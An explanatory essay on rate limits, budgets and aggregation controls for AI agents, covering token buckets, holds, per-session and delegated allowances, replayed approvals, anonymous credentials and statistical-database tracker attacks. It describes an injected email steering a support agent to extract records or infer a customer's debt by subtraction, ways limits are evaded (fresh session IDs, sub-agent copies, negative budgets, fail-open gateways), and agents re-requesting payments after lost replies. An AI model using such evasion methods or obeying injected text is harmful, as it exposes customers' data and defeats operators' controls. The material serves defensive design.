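Agents tend to work in bursts. The support agent opens three records within a second, then spends a minute writing a reply. A limit of one record every three minutes would make it wait in the middle of a ticket, even though its average rate is low. A bucket with $b = 10$ and $r = 20$ an hour handles the burst without delay, and over an eight-hour day it allows at most $10 + 20 \times 8 = 170$ records. An attacker who takes over the agent can read ten records immediately and then one every three minutes. The capacity therefore limits how much the agent can do before anyone could react, and the refill rate limits how fast the damage grows after that.

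If $r = 0$, the bucket is a budget, an allowance that doesn't refill, so the agent can take at most $b$ actions in total. With any positive refill rate, the limit on total actions, $b + rt$, grows without bound over time.

### Requests that arrive together

These guarantees depend on the limiter handling one request at a time. But agents often send several tool calls at once, and a large service may run many copies of its limiter.

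Suppose the support agent may open five records on a ticket and has already opened four. It then requests ten more in ten simultaneous calls. The check runs separately for each call, and each run reads a total of 4 and approves the request because one more record would make 5. Each call then adds its record to the total, which ends at 14. Every check applied the rule correctly, but to an out-of-date total. An attacker who knows about this gap can exploit it.

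If the size of a request is known beforehand, the limiter can check and update the total in a single step that no other request can interrupt. One of the ten calls then succeeds and nine fail. A database query is harder to limit because nobody knows how many rows it will return until it has run. The limiter can reserve an allowance before the query runs and replace it with the actual count afterwards, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card at check-in and charges the actual bill at check-out.

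Let $U$ be the quantity already used, $H$ the quantity on hold for requests still in progress, $h$ the most that the new request could use, and $L$ the limit. The limiter admits the request only if

$$U + H + h \le L,$$

and in the same step it adds $h$ to $H$. When the request finishes, the limiter removes the hold and adds the quantity actually used to $U$. As long as no request uses more than its hold, $U + H$ never exceeds $L$, however many requests run at once.

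The guarantee depends on $h$ being a true maximum. For a query, the tool can ensure this by capping the number of records returned. If the agent may read five more records, the tool reserves five and limits the query to five. If the query returns only two, the tool releases the other three.

Amazon's gateway for agents is looser in limiting tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure usage. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, the gateway estimates the length of the incoming text and deducts it from the allowance before passing a request to a language model. It corrects the figure when the model's provider reports the real usage, which includes the reply. A long reply can therefore push the total over the limit before the gateway corrects its count. That is probably acceptable for controlling costs, since the next requests will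 have to wait, but it would be a poor way to limit payments.

Holds can also block queries that would have fit within the limit. If the agent sends two queries at once and each reserves five records, the limiter rejects the second, even though each might have needed only one.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action happened. Suppose an agent sends a $400 payment and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the payment went through but the limiter releases the hold, the agent can spend $400 more than it should. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice.

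*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that handles actions whose outcome may be unknown. Before sending a request to an outside service, the system makes a lasting record of what it is about to do and reserves whatever limited authority the action needs. Afterwards, it records either a definite outcome or an unknown one. When it restarts after a crash, it may ask the service for a receipt, if the service supports that, but it doesn't assume that the action failed or blindly resend the request.

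For a hard limit, it is safest to keep the $400 on hold until someone finds out what happened. Otherwise an attacker could gain extra allowance by breaking connections. But these holds can pile up until an honest agent has no allowance left, so a person needs a way to clear them.

Zhang also says that a budget doesn't authorise the action it measures. An agent with $600 remaining still needs a permission that covers the purchase. In the main test suite, Zhang reports no unauthorised effects among 119, which suggests that the combined checks work as designed on those tasks. The result doesn't show how often real agents lose track of a payment.

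### How much a rate limit helps the support desk

Suppose the company limits its support agent's breadth to 1,000 new records a day. An attacker who keeps control of the agent for 100 days can still read the whole table.

| Limit on the support agent | What it takes to read all 100,000 records |
|---|---|
| None, at ten one-record calls a second | Under three hours |
| 1,000 new records a day | 100 days |
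| 100 new records a day | 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years |
| 5 records per ticket | 20,000 tickets |
| 1,000 different records over the agent's lifetime | Impossible, because the agent stops at 1% of the table |

The daily limit brings the agent back to roughly the speed of a support worker, so the protection again depends on somebody noticing. If it takes a time $t_d$ to discover the problem and cut the agent off, the bucket formula gives the largest possible loss directly:

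$$\text{records lost} \le b + r\,t_d.$$

If a limit has a capacity of 1,000 records and refills by 1,000 a day, a theft discovered after three days can take at most 4,000 records. One discovered after six days can take at most 7,000. Six days is about the time between the bulk export of Cloudflare's support cases and the day Cloudflare heard of the theft. If nobody ever notices the theft, the limit only delays the loss of the whole table. Halving the detection time reduces the loss almost as much as halving the daily limit, and it doesn't slow legitimate work.

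Delay protects some data more than other data. If a company replaces its API tokens every month, most of the tokens an attacker collects over 100 days will have stopped working by the end, but customers' dates of birth will still be correct.

The company needs a limit that doesn't refill if it wants to prevent the loss of the whole table rather than slow it down. A lifetime limit of 1,000 different records does this, but it doesn't suit an agent that works on the support desk permanently. If the desk handles 300 tickets a day and each one requires two new records, legitimate work would use up the allowance on the second day. Lifetime limits suit tasks that end, such as processing 200 refunds. The company could limit an agent doing that task to 250 customers and withdraw its access afterwards.

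For the permanent agent, the limit of five records per ticket works better, because the allowance grows only when there is new work. But an attacker who can open tickets gets five more records with each one, just as an attacker can get around any counter that restarts with a new session by starting new sessions. With 300 malicious tickets a day, the attacker could collect up to 1,500 records, more than the daily limit would have allowed. The company therefore has reason to use both limits, since the ticket limit restricts the damage from a single malicious email and the daily limit restricts the total from many.

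### Limits that protect the server

The support desk's limits restrict the agent's authority, meaning what it may do for its principal. Many other rate limits in agent products are meant to keep servers running and bills predictable. Microsoft, for example, describes the limits in one of its gateways, set in queries or text tokens per minute, as a way to "manage capacity and costs". The same software can enforce both kinds of limit, but settings that suit capacity are often wrong for authority.

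The Model Context Protocol lists its rate-limit requirement under security, next to access control, so the requirement is evidently meant to do more than manage capacity. It doesn't specify a number. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that each tool call now carries the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main body of the request. Gateways can therefore limit calls to a particular tool without reading the body.

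That makes calls easy to count, but it doesn't reveal their size. In the protocol's execute_sql example, the server requests a copy of the region in a header, while the query stays in the body. A gateway that reads only headers can record that the agent ran a query in a certain region, but not how many rows the query touched. The protocol lets developers copy whole-number arguments into headers, so if a tool has an argument for the maximum number of rows, the gateway could read that number and add up the maximums instead of counting calls.

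Amazon added configurable rate limits to its AgentCore gateway on 6 August 2026 (Kamino, 2026, *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*). AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that a company can group requests by caller, tool, destination or a combination of these. Each group has its own allowance, and a request has to pass every limit that applies to it. A company could set a high limit for a search tool and a low one for a tool that deletes records. It can also block a group by setting its rate to zero.

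This is flexible, but several features are better suited to managing capacity than to limiting authority. The gateway counts each request as one unit, whether it takes 50 milliseconds or 90 seconds, and so whether it reads one record or all of them. Request limits are set per second or per minute, so the lowest whole-number limit above zero, one request a minute, still allows 1,440 a day. At one record per request, the support agent could read the whole table in about 69 days, and on an ordinary ticket it would have to wait a minute between records. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a separate AWS feature that keeps running totals over a longer stretch of work, within one session.

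The gateway also applies rate limits before it checks the agent's permissions, so refused requests count toward the agent's allowance. This makes some sense if the aim is to limit load, because refused requests also take work to handle. But the count overstates what the agent has done. A confused agent that tries 20 forbidden calls in a minute could use up its allowance without reading a single record, and its next legitimate request would fail.

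The most important difference is that the gateway by default lets requests through when the rate-limit service breaks down, which is known as failing open. During such an outage, rate limits at the gateway stop working, and so does any block that relies only on a rate limit of zero. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* calls the gateway the natural place for limits that hold however an agent behaves, but AWS warns customers not to rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary.

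A limit that protects capacity can reasonably fail open, since a fault in the limiter shouldn't take down a working service. A limit on authority should normally fail closed, which means refusing requests when the limiter can't check the total. Podala Narasimha's sample rules for Kubernetes have this setting, so an error in the check blocks the agent's change. A broken counter then stops legitimate work too. If the support desk's counter fails for ten minutes, customers wait ten minutes for a reply, but an agent with no limit, reading ten records a second, could read 6,000 in that time.

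## Whose actions are added together

A limit restricts an agent only if the agent can't get a second counter. In practice, the software that enforces a limit keeps many totals at once, and a label on each request, such as an access token, a session ID or an account name, determines which total the request adds to. If each label comes with a limit of $L$, someone who can obtain $m$ labels can do up to

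$$m \times L$$

in all. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another label.

| One total for each | How the total restarts or splits by accident | How someone gets around it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The token expires and the software fetches a new one | Request several tokens |
| Session | A crash makes the software start a new session | Send a new session ID |
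| Agent | The agent hands work to other agents | Start more copies of the agent |
| Principal | One person has a work account and a private one | Open many accounts |
| Resource | A reporting system holds a second copy of the data | Read the copy |

A total kept at the resource is usually the hardest to evade, but it also counts the most people's work against one limit. If the support desk's database releases at most 1,000 records a day to all agents together, an attacker can't get more by starting new sessions or agents. But an attacker who takes all 1,000 in the morning also prevents legitimate agents from getting any until the next day. The smaller limit per ticket keeps one malicious email from using up the shared allowance.

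### Starting a new session

AWS's temporal policies, which can limit an agent based on its earlier calls, keep a separate history for each session. The caller, not the gateway, supplies the session ID. AWS warns in its security notes that a limit such as "at most N calls per session" starts a new count with each new session.

If the support agent may read five records per session but its software sends a new session ID with every request, the agent can read the whole table while each session's total stays at one. This could happen without an attacker. A developer might have the program generate a random ID whenever it starts, so the count resets each time the program restarts after a crash.

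It would be safer for the ticket system to derive the ID from the ticket number, in code the agent can't change. Even then, a temporal policy can cover at most 24 hours, so on a ticket that stays open for three days, the agent could read about 15 records instead of five.

Administrators can also reset the counts by accident. When a company adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. So a company that tightens a limit because one agent looks suspicious also clears that agent's total.

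According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the service combines the session ID with the end user's identity, so two users who send the same ID have separate histories. This stops one user from using up another's allowance, but it doesn't stop either of them from starting a new session.

### Handing work to other agents

Agents often give parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose an agent may send 100 messages and starts ten sub-agents. If each sub-agent inherits a copy of the allowance, the group may send $100 + 10 \times 100 = 1{,}100$ messages. If each sub-agent can start ten more on the same terms, the group may send 11,100. If the first agent has to divide its allowance instead, for example by keeping ten messages and giving nine to each sub-agent, the group may send 100 in total.

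Splitting the limit requires someone to guess how many messages each sub-agent will need. One may run out with work left to do while another has messages to spare. All eleven agents could share a single total instead, but then one faulty sub-agent could use it all up.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a "delegation budget" that passes from a person to an agent to its sub-agents. The budget has six ceilings, which limit how many times agents may hand work on, the total potential damage (the "blast radius"), the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combining of actions across domains, and the cost of computing. Software outside the model sets the ceilings at the start of a session and keeps track of them. A sub-agent's ceilings cannot be higher than its parent's.

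The company measures blast radius by giving each resource a score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems are affected, 40% on how hard the effect is to undo, and 20% on sensitivity. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14 and a customer's personal record gets 0.72.

The default blast-radius ceiling for a sub-agent is 70% of its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent too. If the parent has a ceiling of 10 and has used 4, it has 6 left. Its sub-agent gets a ceiling of 7, starts from 4, and so has 3 left. Writing $p_i$ for the $i$-th agent in the chain, $\beta_{\max}$ for its ceiling and $\beta_{\text{used}}$ for the amount used, these rules guarantee that

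$$\beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{used}}(p_i) \;\le\; \beta_{\max}(p_{i-1}) - \beta_{\text{used}}(p_{i-1}).$$

Muruaga uses this inequality to prove that no agent can reach more than the one above it. This guarantee is useful if an attacker takes over one sub-agent, the main case the design addresses. But the inequality limits each sub-agent relative to its parent and doesn't limit the sub-agents' total. Ten sub-agents started at the point above would each have 3 left, or 30 in total, when their parent had only 6. If the same 70% rule applied to the 100 messages, the group could send $100 + 10 \times 70 = 800$. To keep the group at 100, the software would also have to split the allowance among the agents or keep one total for all of them.

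Muruaga tested 99 simulated chains of two to eight steps, and all produced the expected result. The software also blocked a third money transfer when the budget allowed two. Of the 24 attack variants Muruaga designed, the only one that succeeded read data in one session and sent it out in another. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation, and AWS warns about the same gap.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits budgets between agents. A budget can cover tool calls, dollars and the text tokens a model processes. When one agent hands work to a new agent, the library subtracts the new agent's allowance from the first agent's. If the first agent has a limit on tool calls, the new agent must have one too.

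For a parent with allowance $B$ that gives its children $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the parent keeps

$$B - (b_1 + \dots + b_n), \qquad \text{where every } b_i \ge 0 .$$

Version 0.0.3 of Concordat didn't enforce the condition that no allowance may be negative, so an agent with 10 tool calls could give a sub-agent −90 and keep $10 - (-90) = 100$. The two allowances still added up to 10, but nothing made the sub-agent offset the agent's 90 extra calls. That version could also keep running after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. The main experiments test whether agents wait for a customer's confirmation, so they provide little evidence about how well split budgets work in practice.

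### Spending one approval twice

A user who approves a payment normally approves it once, which amounts to a budget of one payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can exceed that budget even when every access token works only once. In its example, a user confirms a $500 transfer, which succeeds, but the reply gets lost, as with the $400 payment earlier. The agent asks again, receives a new token and transfers another $500. The agent used each token only once, so counting uses per token doesn't catch the duplicate transfer.

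To find out how often agents repeat themselves like this, Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions. They combined each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran every combination three times with each family, 10,152 runs in all. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| What went wrong | Runs in which the agent repeated the request |
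|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

A system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request. These figures show that agents commonly retry after a reply goes missing, but not how often they pay twice in ordinary work, because the experimenters made the outcome uncertain in every run.

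Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, counts uses against the authorisation instead of the token. It keeps a lasting record of each authorisation, identified by the exact action (the actor, the operation, all its details and its target) and the specific confirmation the user gave. If the agent asks again, CapLease finds the existing record and grants no new allowance. Like Zhang's Agent libOS, it records each action before the action starts, and only one request can complete that recording step.

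If the software crashes before it receives the result, it sends the request again with the same reference number. A bank that recognises the number returns the earlier result instead of making another payment. In 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the software, duplicate effects occurred only when the receiving service didn't recognise these numbers. A company therefore can't guarantee by itself that each payment is made only once.

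The researchers also compared CapLease with existing defences on 282 workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, which check whether an action is authorised, stopped between 89% and 99% of unauthorised first actions but allowed every repeat made under a fresh token. CapLease combined with an authorisation check stopped all the unauthorised first actions and all the repeats. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, which suggests that companies can get the benefit by keeping the right records, without a new kind of token.

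The record also has to match calls that express the same action in different forms, such as "$500" and "500.00 USD". In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, the record missed 13.9% of them, and the researchers reduced this to 0.9% by adding rules for each tool. A user who wants to pay twice can confirm twice. But if an agent reacts to a timeout by asking for a new confirmation, a user who thinks the first payment failed may confirm again and pay twice by mistake.

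### Many accounts acting as one

Counting per principal covers all of a person's tokens, sessions and agents, but only if the company can tell that they belong to the same person. Fraudulent accounts can make this difficult. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 such accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

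That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. A limit of 1,000 per account would not have affected the average account, although some accounts may have had far more exchanges. Anthropic also reports that one proxy network, a service that resells access, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

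All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three labs and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. None of the labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The general lesson is that a label has to be scarce. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, argues that rate limits make sense only if they depend on something an attacker can't cheaply copy, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. If an account costs $c$ and allows $L$ records, then collecting $N$ records costs about

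$$c \times \frac{N}{L}.$$

If an account costs $1 and can retrieve at most 1,000 records, a thief can take 100,000 records for $100. If each account instead requires a $20 subscription, the same records cost $2,000. Halving the limit per account doubles either price. A thief might still pay $2,000 for valuable data, so making accounts expensive works best against abuse that earns little per request, such as spam.

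The other approach is to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic used internet addresses, details of the requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing to do this. Once a company has linked 500 accounts, it can apply one limit to all of them. But the same methods can link the accounts of an honest person who has reasons to keep them apart, or wrongly link strangers who share an office network.

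### Limiting people without identifying them

Cryptographers have tried to avoid this trade-off with credentials that limit how much someone can do but don't reveal who they are. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that agents make the need more urgent, because thousands of people's agents may run on the same AI company's servers, with the same software and similar internet addresses. A website that blocks the source of an attack could block all of these agents.

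Cloudflare describes how a protocol called Privacy Pass could help. A user logs in to the AI company, which allows each user, say, 100 single-use passes an hour. To get a pass, the user's software picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, which signs it without seeing the original number. The signature remains valid after the software removes the disguise. When the agent visits a website, it hands over the number and the signature. The website checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the number before. Even if the website and the issuer compare their records, they can't tell from the pass which user it came from.

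This enforces a total, but not very flexibly. Each pass requires about half a kilobyte of extra data. A website that detects an attack can't cancel the attacker's remaining passes, and a user can't safely show the same pass to two websites, because the websites could compare their records.

Newer designs put the counter inside the credential. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the user proves that the hidden counter is above zero without revealing its value, and the website returns a new credential with a lower counter. The user needs this new credential before making the next request, which would slow down an agent that sends many requests at once. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a rival design that lets a user present one credential up to a fixed number of times and can handle simultaneous requests. But the internet standards group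 working on that design abandoned it in July 2026 because the group couldn't find an attractive version that would keep users' requests unlinkable against a quantum computer, according to the public record of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

All of these designs rely on somebody to hand out credentials sparingly. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes that organisations which already know a user, such as a shop or a subscription service, issue endorsements. The user exchanges an endorsement for a credential that works at other websites. A malicious user who holds $E$ endorsements, and can make $X$ requests before a website withdraws a credential, can make $X \times E$ requests in total.

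The organisation therefore has to limit the endorsements each user gets and remember whom it has endorsed. If it loses that record, it will issue too many. Anyone who steals its signing key can create unlimited endorsements. The website can't easily tell which organisation was careless, because the design hides where each endorsement came from. Mozilla, which is developing a similar system, expects that websites would have to set the starting allowance low enough for the weakest organisation they trust. It proposes collecting encrypted statistics on abuse to identify bad organisations.

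An agent could use its principal's credential, so that the principal loses access if the agent misbehaves. A person and all their agents would then share one limit at each website, as long as the person can't collect many endorsements.

Anonymity also rules out some kinds of enforcement. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, acknowledge that a website using their version can't keep a list of banned agents or audit what a particular agent did. Some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, also become harder to detect.

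The support desk would lose more than it gained by giving up these abilities. The company already knows which agents it runs, and after a leak it has to find out whose records they read. Linking all its agents' actions reveals little about anyone's private life, except perhaps how its employees work, so the company should count those actions together under its own name. A news site that wants to stop agents from overloading it has much less reason to link visits. It only has to check that each visitor is below the limit, and a linked history could show what a person's agent has been reading about an illness or a divorce.

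Even with perfect identification, two people could each stay within their own limits and combine what their agents collect. Database designers have faced this problem for decades.

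## What many permitted database queries reveal

In the textbook example, an intelligence agency's operator will give a caller one employee's phone number, but the complete phone book is classified. Each entry is harmless alone, but the whole book would show how many people work for the agency and in which departments. Security researchers call this the aggregation problem. *NCSC Technical Report*, a mid-1990s survey for the US government by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, gives a clearer case from network management. An attacker gains little by learning that one or two circuits are down, but a list of every failed circuit would show whether the network now depends on a single remaining link, which the attacker could then cut.

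Teresa Lunt, a computer scientist at SRI International, gave the phone book problem its usual form in 1989, according to *A comprehensive view on quantity based aggregation for cadastral databases* (Al Khalil, Gabillon and Capolsini, 2017). A user may learn at most $k$ of the book's $n$ entries, or "k out of n". This limits breadth, and the user's allowance never resets.

### Counting what each user has seen

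As with tool calls, a cap on the size of each answer doesn't limit the total. Dividing the book doesn't work well either. Suppose it has 1,000 entries and any collection of more than 300 is secret. The agency could split the book into ten blocks of 100 and let each employee read three blocks, but an employee who needs one number from a fourth block couldn't get it.

Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, proposed keeping an account for each user, so that nobody could "nibble" at a secret through a series of small requests. A later paper by the same researchers, Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, sets out the details. For each protected collection, the database stores the largest number of entries a user may see, $T$, and the number that this user has already seen, $D$. When a query arrives, the software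 works out how many entries of the collection the answer would disclose for the first time, $M$, and answers only if

$$D + M \le T.$$

An entry that a user requests twice counts only once toward the user's limit. To save space, the software stores descriptions of what it has disclosed, such as "everyone in division B", instead of lists of entries.

The first version of the scheme had a gap, which the later paper illustrates with a phone book of ten people. Suppose the names of the people in room 307 of building 1 are sensitive. A user asks for the names of everyone in building 1 and gets five. The user then asks who works in rooms 305 and 455 of that building, in two separate queries, and gets three of those five names in total. The other two people, Jones and Helmick, must be in room 307. The first version would have counted nothing toward the limit, because the first query didn't ask for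 room numbers and the others asked about different rooms.

Marks and colleagues closed the gap by counting an answer against the user's allowance whenever it names people who might belong to the protected group. The first query now uses up two entries of the allowance for room 307. But if the agency has to publish the staff list for building 1, the user can get those five names without a query. The agency can fix this by protecting room assignments throughout the building, but that makes the database less useful. The scheme also assumes a single table whose contents don't change, and two users who pool their answers can still defeat it.

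### Why few people worked on the problem

In 1996, Marks and colleagues called recent work on aggregation "meager". Two decades later, Al Khalil and colleagues knew of only one direct treatment of the quantity problem besides their own, the scheme just described.

Part of the reason was the difficulty of tracking everything a user had seen, which, Ashby and colleagues write, "has seemed insurmountable". The other reason was doubt about the rule itself. If one phone number is harmless and 1,000 are secret, somebody has to decide how many make a secret, and few could justify a particular number. Thomas Hinke, who described the problem in 1988, set it aside partly for this reason. Some researchers thought such rules were fundamentally unsound.

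Burns's *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993) records a discussion of this at a 1991 workshop. For some US Army systems, five or fewer records were unclassified, but more than five were secret. Some participants thought the army was trying to protect a conclusion someone could draw from the records, so a control should check for that conclusion instead of counting records. This is a good objection when someone can name the conclusion. For the circuit list, for example, a program could check whether the disclosed outages reveal a single point of failure. A customer database often has no hidden conclusion to protect. The harm from a leak depends mostly on how many people's details get out, so it makes sense to limit that number even if nobody can justify choosing a limit of 300 over 299.

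French Polynesia's land registry had a practical need for such a count. The government wanted to let anyone look up the owner of any parcel online, without letting anyone list all the owners in an area or all the land belonging to one family. Until then, people had to come to the office and ask a clerk, which kept requests occasional. A website would remove this protection, which again came from human pace.

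Al Khalil and colleagues found that "area" was hard to define in a rule. If each district has its own allowance, a user can pick a neighbourhood that straddles a boundary and draw on two allowances. So they gave every parcel its own zone, consisting of the parcel and its neighbours, and limited how many owners a user may learn in each zone. They also tried to make collusion between users harder. Preventing it completely would require hiding at least one owner in a zone from everybody, which would conflict with the right to look up any parcel, so the administrator has to choose how much collusion to tolerate.

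### How totals reveal a salary

The army's rule also made the average of more than five records secret. People who publish statistics usually have the opposite concern, because an average over one person is that person's figure. A statistical database gives out counts, totals and averages for groups but never an individual's record. Its simplest protection is query-set-size control, which refuses to answer about groups that are too small or too large. If the database has $n$ records, it answers only when the number of matching records is between $k$ and $n-k$. (Here $k$ is a minimum, whereas in Lunt's phrase it was a maximum.)

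*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how easily a user can get around this control. Its example is an invented college with 12 staff and students, five of them women. With $k = 2$, the database answers only queries about groups of 2 to 10 people.

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25K |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15K |
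| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22K |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3K |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25K |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. The database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, because only one record matches. So the user asks how many women there are (5) and how many women are not computer science professors (4). The difference confirms that Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The user then asks for the total salary of each group, gets $90K and $75K, and subtracts to find that Dodd earns $15K. All four queries concern groups of four or five people, well within the permitted range.

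Without the upper limit of $n-k$, the user could do a simpler version of the same subtraction by asking for the total of all 12 salaries ($194K) and the total for everyone except female computer science professors ($179K).

Denning and colleagues call the description "women other than computer science professors" a tracker. It works only for Dodd, and the user has to know something about her to construct it. They then show that a single description, called a general tracker, can work for every target. Any description $T$ that matches between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records is a general tracker. In the college that range is 4 to 8 people, so "men", which matches 7, qualifies.

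Let $q(C)$ be the total salary of a group $C$ that is too small for the database to answer about. Then

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T).$$

Everyone is either in $T$ or outside it, so the first two terms count every person once and the members of $C$ a second time. Subtracting the last two terms removes everyone once and leaves $C$. For Dodd, the total for men and female computer science professors is $119K, and the total for women is $90K. Subtracting the totals for men ($104K) and women ($90K) leaves $15K.

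The size control can't block any of these queries. The group "$C$ or $T$" has at least $2k$ members, because $T$ does. It has fewer than $k + (n - 2k) = n - k$ members, because $C$ has fewer than $k$ and $T$ has at most $n - 2k$. The same holds with "not $T$" in place of $T$. Once the user has the totals for men and for women, each further secret takes only two queries.

Almost every database has a general tracker. Denning and colleagues prove that one exists whenever $n \ge 4k$ and the records fall into at least $2k+1$ distinguishable groups. One is also easy to find. If the support desk's database of 100,000 customers refused queries about groups of fewer than 1,000, any description that matched between 2,000 and 98,000 customers would be a general tracker, such as "customers who joined before 2024".

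Raising $k$ above a quarter of the database rules out general trackers, but a method using two descriptions still works for $k$ up to a third. At a third, the college would answer only queries about groups of 4 to 8 of its 12 people, and those answers would still reveal Dodd's salary. Denning and colleagues conclude that a database can't keep individual figures completely secret while giving exact statistics about any group a user describes.

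Companies still use minimum group sizes. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* describes a setting that requires each group in an answer to contain a minimum number of different people or households, not just rows. This prevents one customer with 50 orders from counting as a group of 50. But a minimum alone doesn't prevent subtraction, because both groups in the attack on Dodd would meet it. AWS warns of a related gap in a service for querying another company's data. If a partner is allowed to put any expression inside a sum, they can write one that adds up only the records from a single postcode, isolating a small group inside a large one.

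### Limiting how much queries overlap

The subtraction reveals Dodd's salary because the two groups are nearly the same. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied what happens if the database refuses queries that overlap too much with earlier ones. In their model, each query returns the total for exactly $k$ records, and no two queries may have more than $r$ records in common. The user already knows $l$ of the values. To work out one more value, the user needs at least

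$$1 + \frac{k - (l+1)}{r}$$

queries.

The first query adds up $k$ values. To isolate one of them, the user has to cancel all the others, apart from the $l$ that the user already knows. That leaves $k - (l+1)$ values to cancel. The user can cancel an unknown value only if it also appears in another query, and each further query can include at most $r$ of them.

A small example has $k = 3$, $r = 2$, no prior knowledge and four people from the college: Adams ($20K), Baker ($15K), Cook ($25K) and Dodd ($15K). The user asks for the total of every group of three.

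| Group | Total |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Cook | $60K |
| Adams, Baker, Dodd | $50K |
| Adams, Cook, Dodd | $60K |
| Baker, Cook, Dodd | $55K |

The last three groups include Dodd three times and everyone else twice. Their totals add up to $165K, and subtracting the first total twice leaves $45K, which is three times Dodd's salary. The formula gives a lower bound of two queries, but the true minimum here is four.

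Stricter settings help less than one might hope. If each query covers ten people and any two queries may share only one person, the formula requires at least 10 queries. Dobkin and colleagues give a method that needs 19, provided the database has at least 91 records. With groups of 100, their method needs 199 queries and 9,901 records. An agent making ten calls a second could send 199 queries in 20 seconds. (A small database can be safe under this control. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, a user with no prior knowledge can't work out anybody's value if there are fewer than 55 records, because there aren't enough people to form the necessary groups.)

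Prior knowledge makes the attack easier. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, a user who already knows five salaries needs at least 5 queries instead of 10. A user who knows nine of the ten salaries in a group needs only one. The database can't account for this unless it records what the user has learned elsewhere.

Users can defeat a check on each user's query history by colluding. One asks for the total salary of all women, and another asks for the total for all women except Dodd. The difference is Dodd's salary, but the check finds no overlap because each user has made only one query.

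In their 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, Adam and Wortmann add that the minimum number of queries is too low to hinder anyone in practice. They also point out that the control restricts honest users. For example, a hospital couldn't publish figures both for all its patients and for those receiving a particular treatment, because the second group lies entirely within the first. Later designers mostly tried other methods, such as checking whether a new answer would reveal something when combined with all the earlier ones, or adding random noise to the answers.

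### An agent that can query a database

Suppose the support company wants an agent to write reports on unpaid bills, and gives it a tool that returns only totals for groups of at least 100 customers. An attacker's email persuades the agent to find out what particular customers in Leeds owe. The agent asks for the total owed by everyone in Leeds, then for the total owed by everyone there except one named customer, and subtracts the second from the first to get what that customer owes. Each answer is a single number, so neither a cap on answer size nor a limit of five records per ticket would block the queries.

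A limit on the number of queries doesn't help much. The agent can reuse the Leeds total, so each further customer takes only one query, and a limit of 20 queries lets it work out what 19 customers owe. The same limit would block a legitimate report on 200 towns, which might need 200 queries and reveal nothing about any individual customer.

Counting the records used for each answer doesn't solve this either. The average bill across all 100,000 customers uses every record but reveals almost nothing about any one customer.

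The company could instead fix the groups in advance. Denning and colleagues mention dividing a database into blocks and answering queries only about whole blocks, so that no series of queries can isolate a person. If every block contained at least 100 customers, the agent could report on each town or any combination of towns, but couldn't leave out one resident. The company could no longer ask questions that cut across the blocks, which seems acceptable for a routine report.

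If a database gives out totals for groups of records, the groups must not overlap, because overlapping totals can be combined to work out individual values. Dobkin and colleagues give the example of nine political donors and twelve fixed totals, each covering three donors grouped by industry, party, region or favour with the government. No single total reveals an individual donation, but all nine donations can be calculated from the twelve totals together. A fixed set of reports can therefore reveal as much as unrestricted queries.

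The limit of five customers per ticket works much better for a tool that returns whole records. An attacker gains nothing from subtraction with such a tool, because the agent sees each record directly and the counter includes it.

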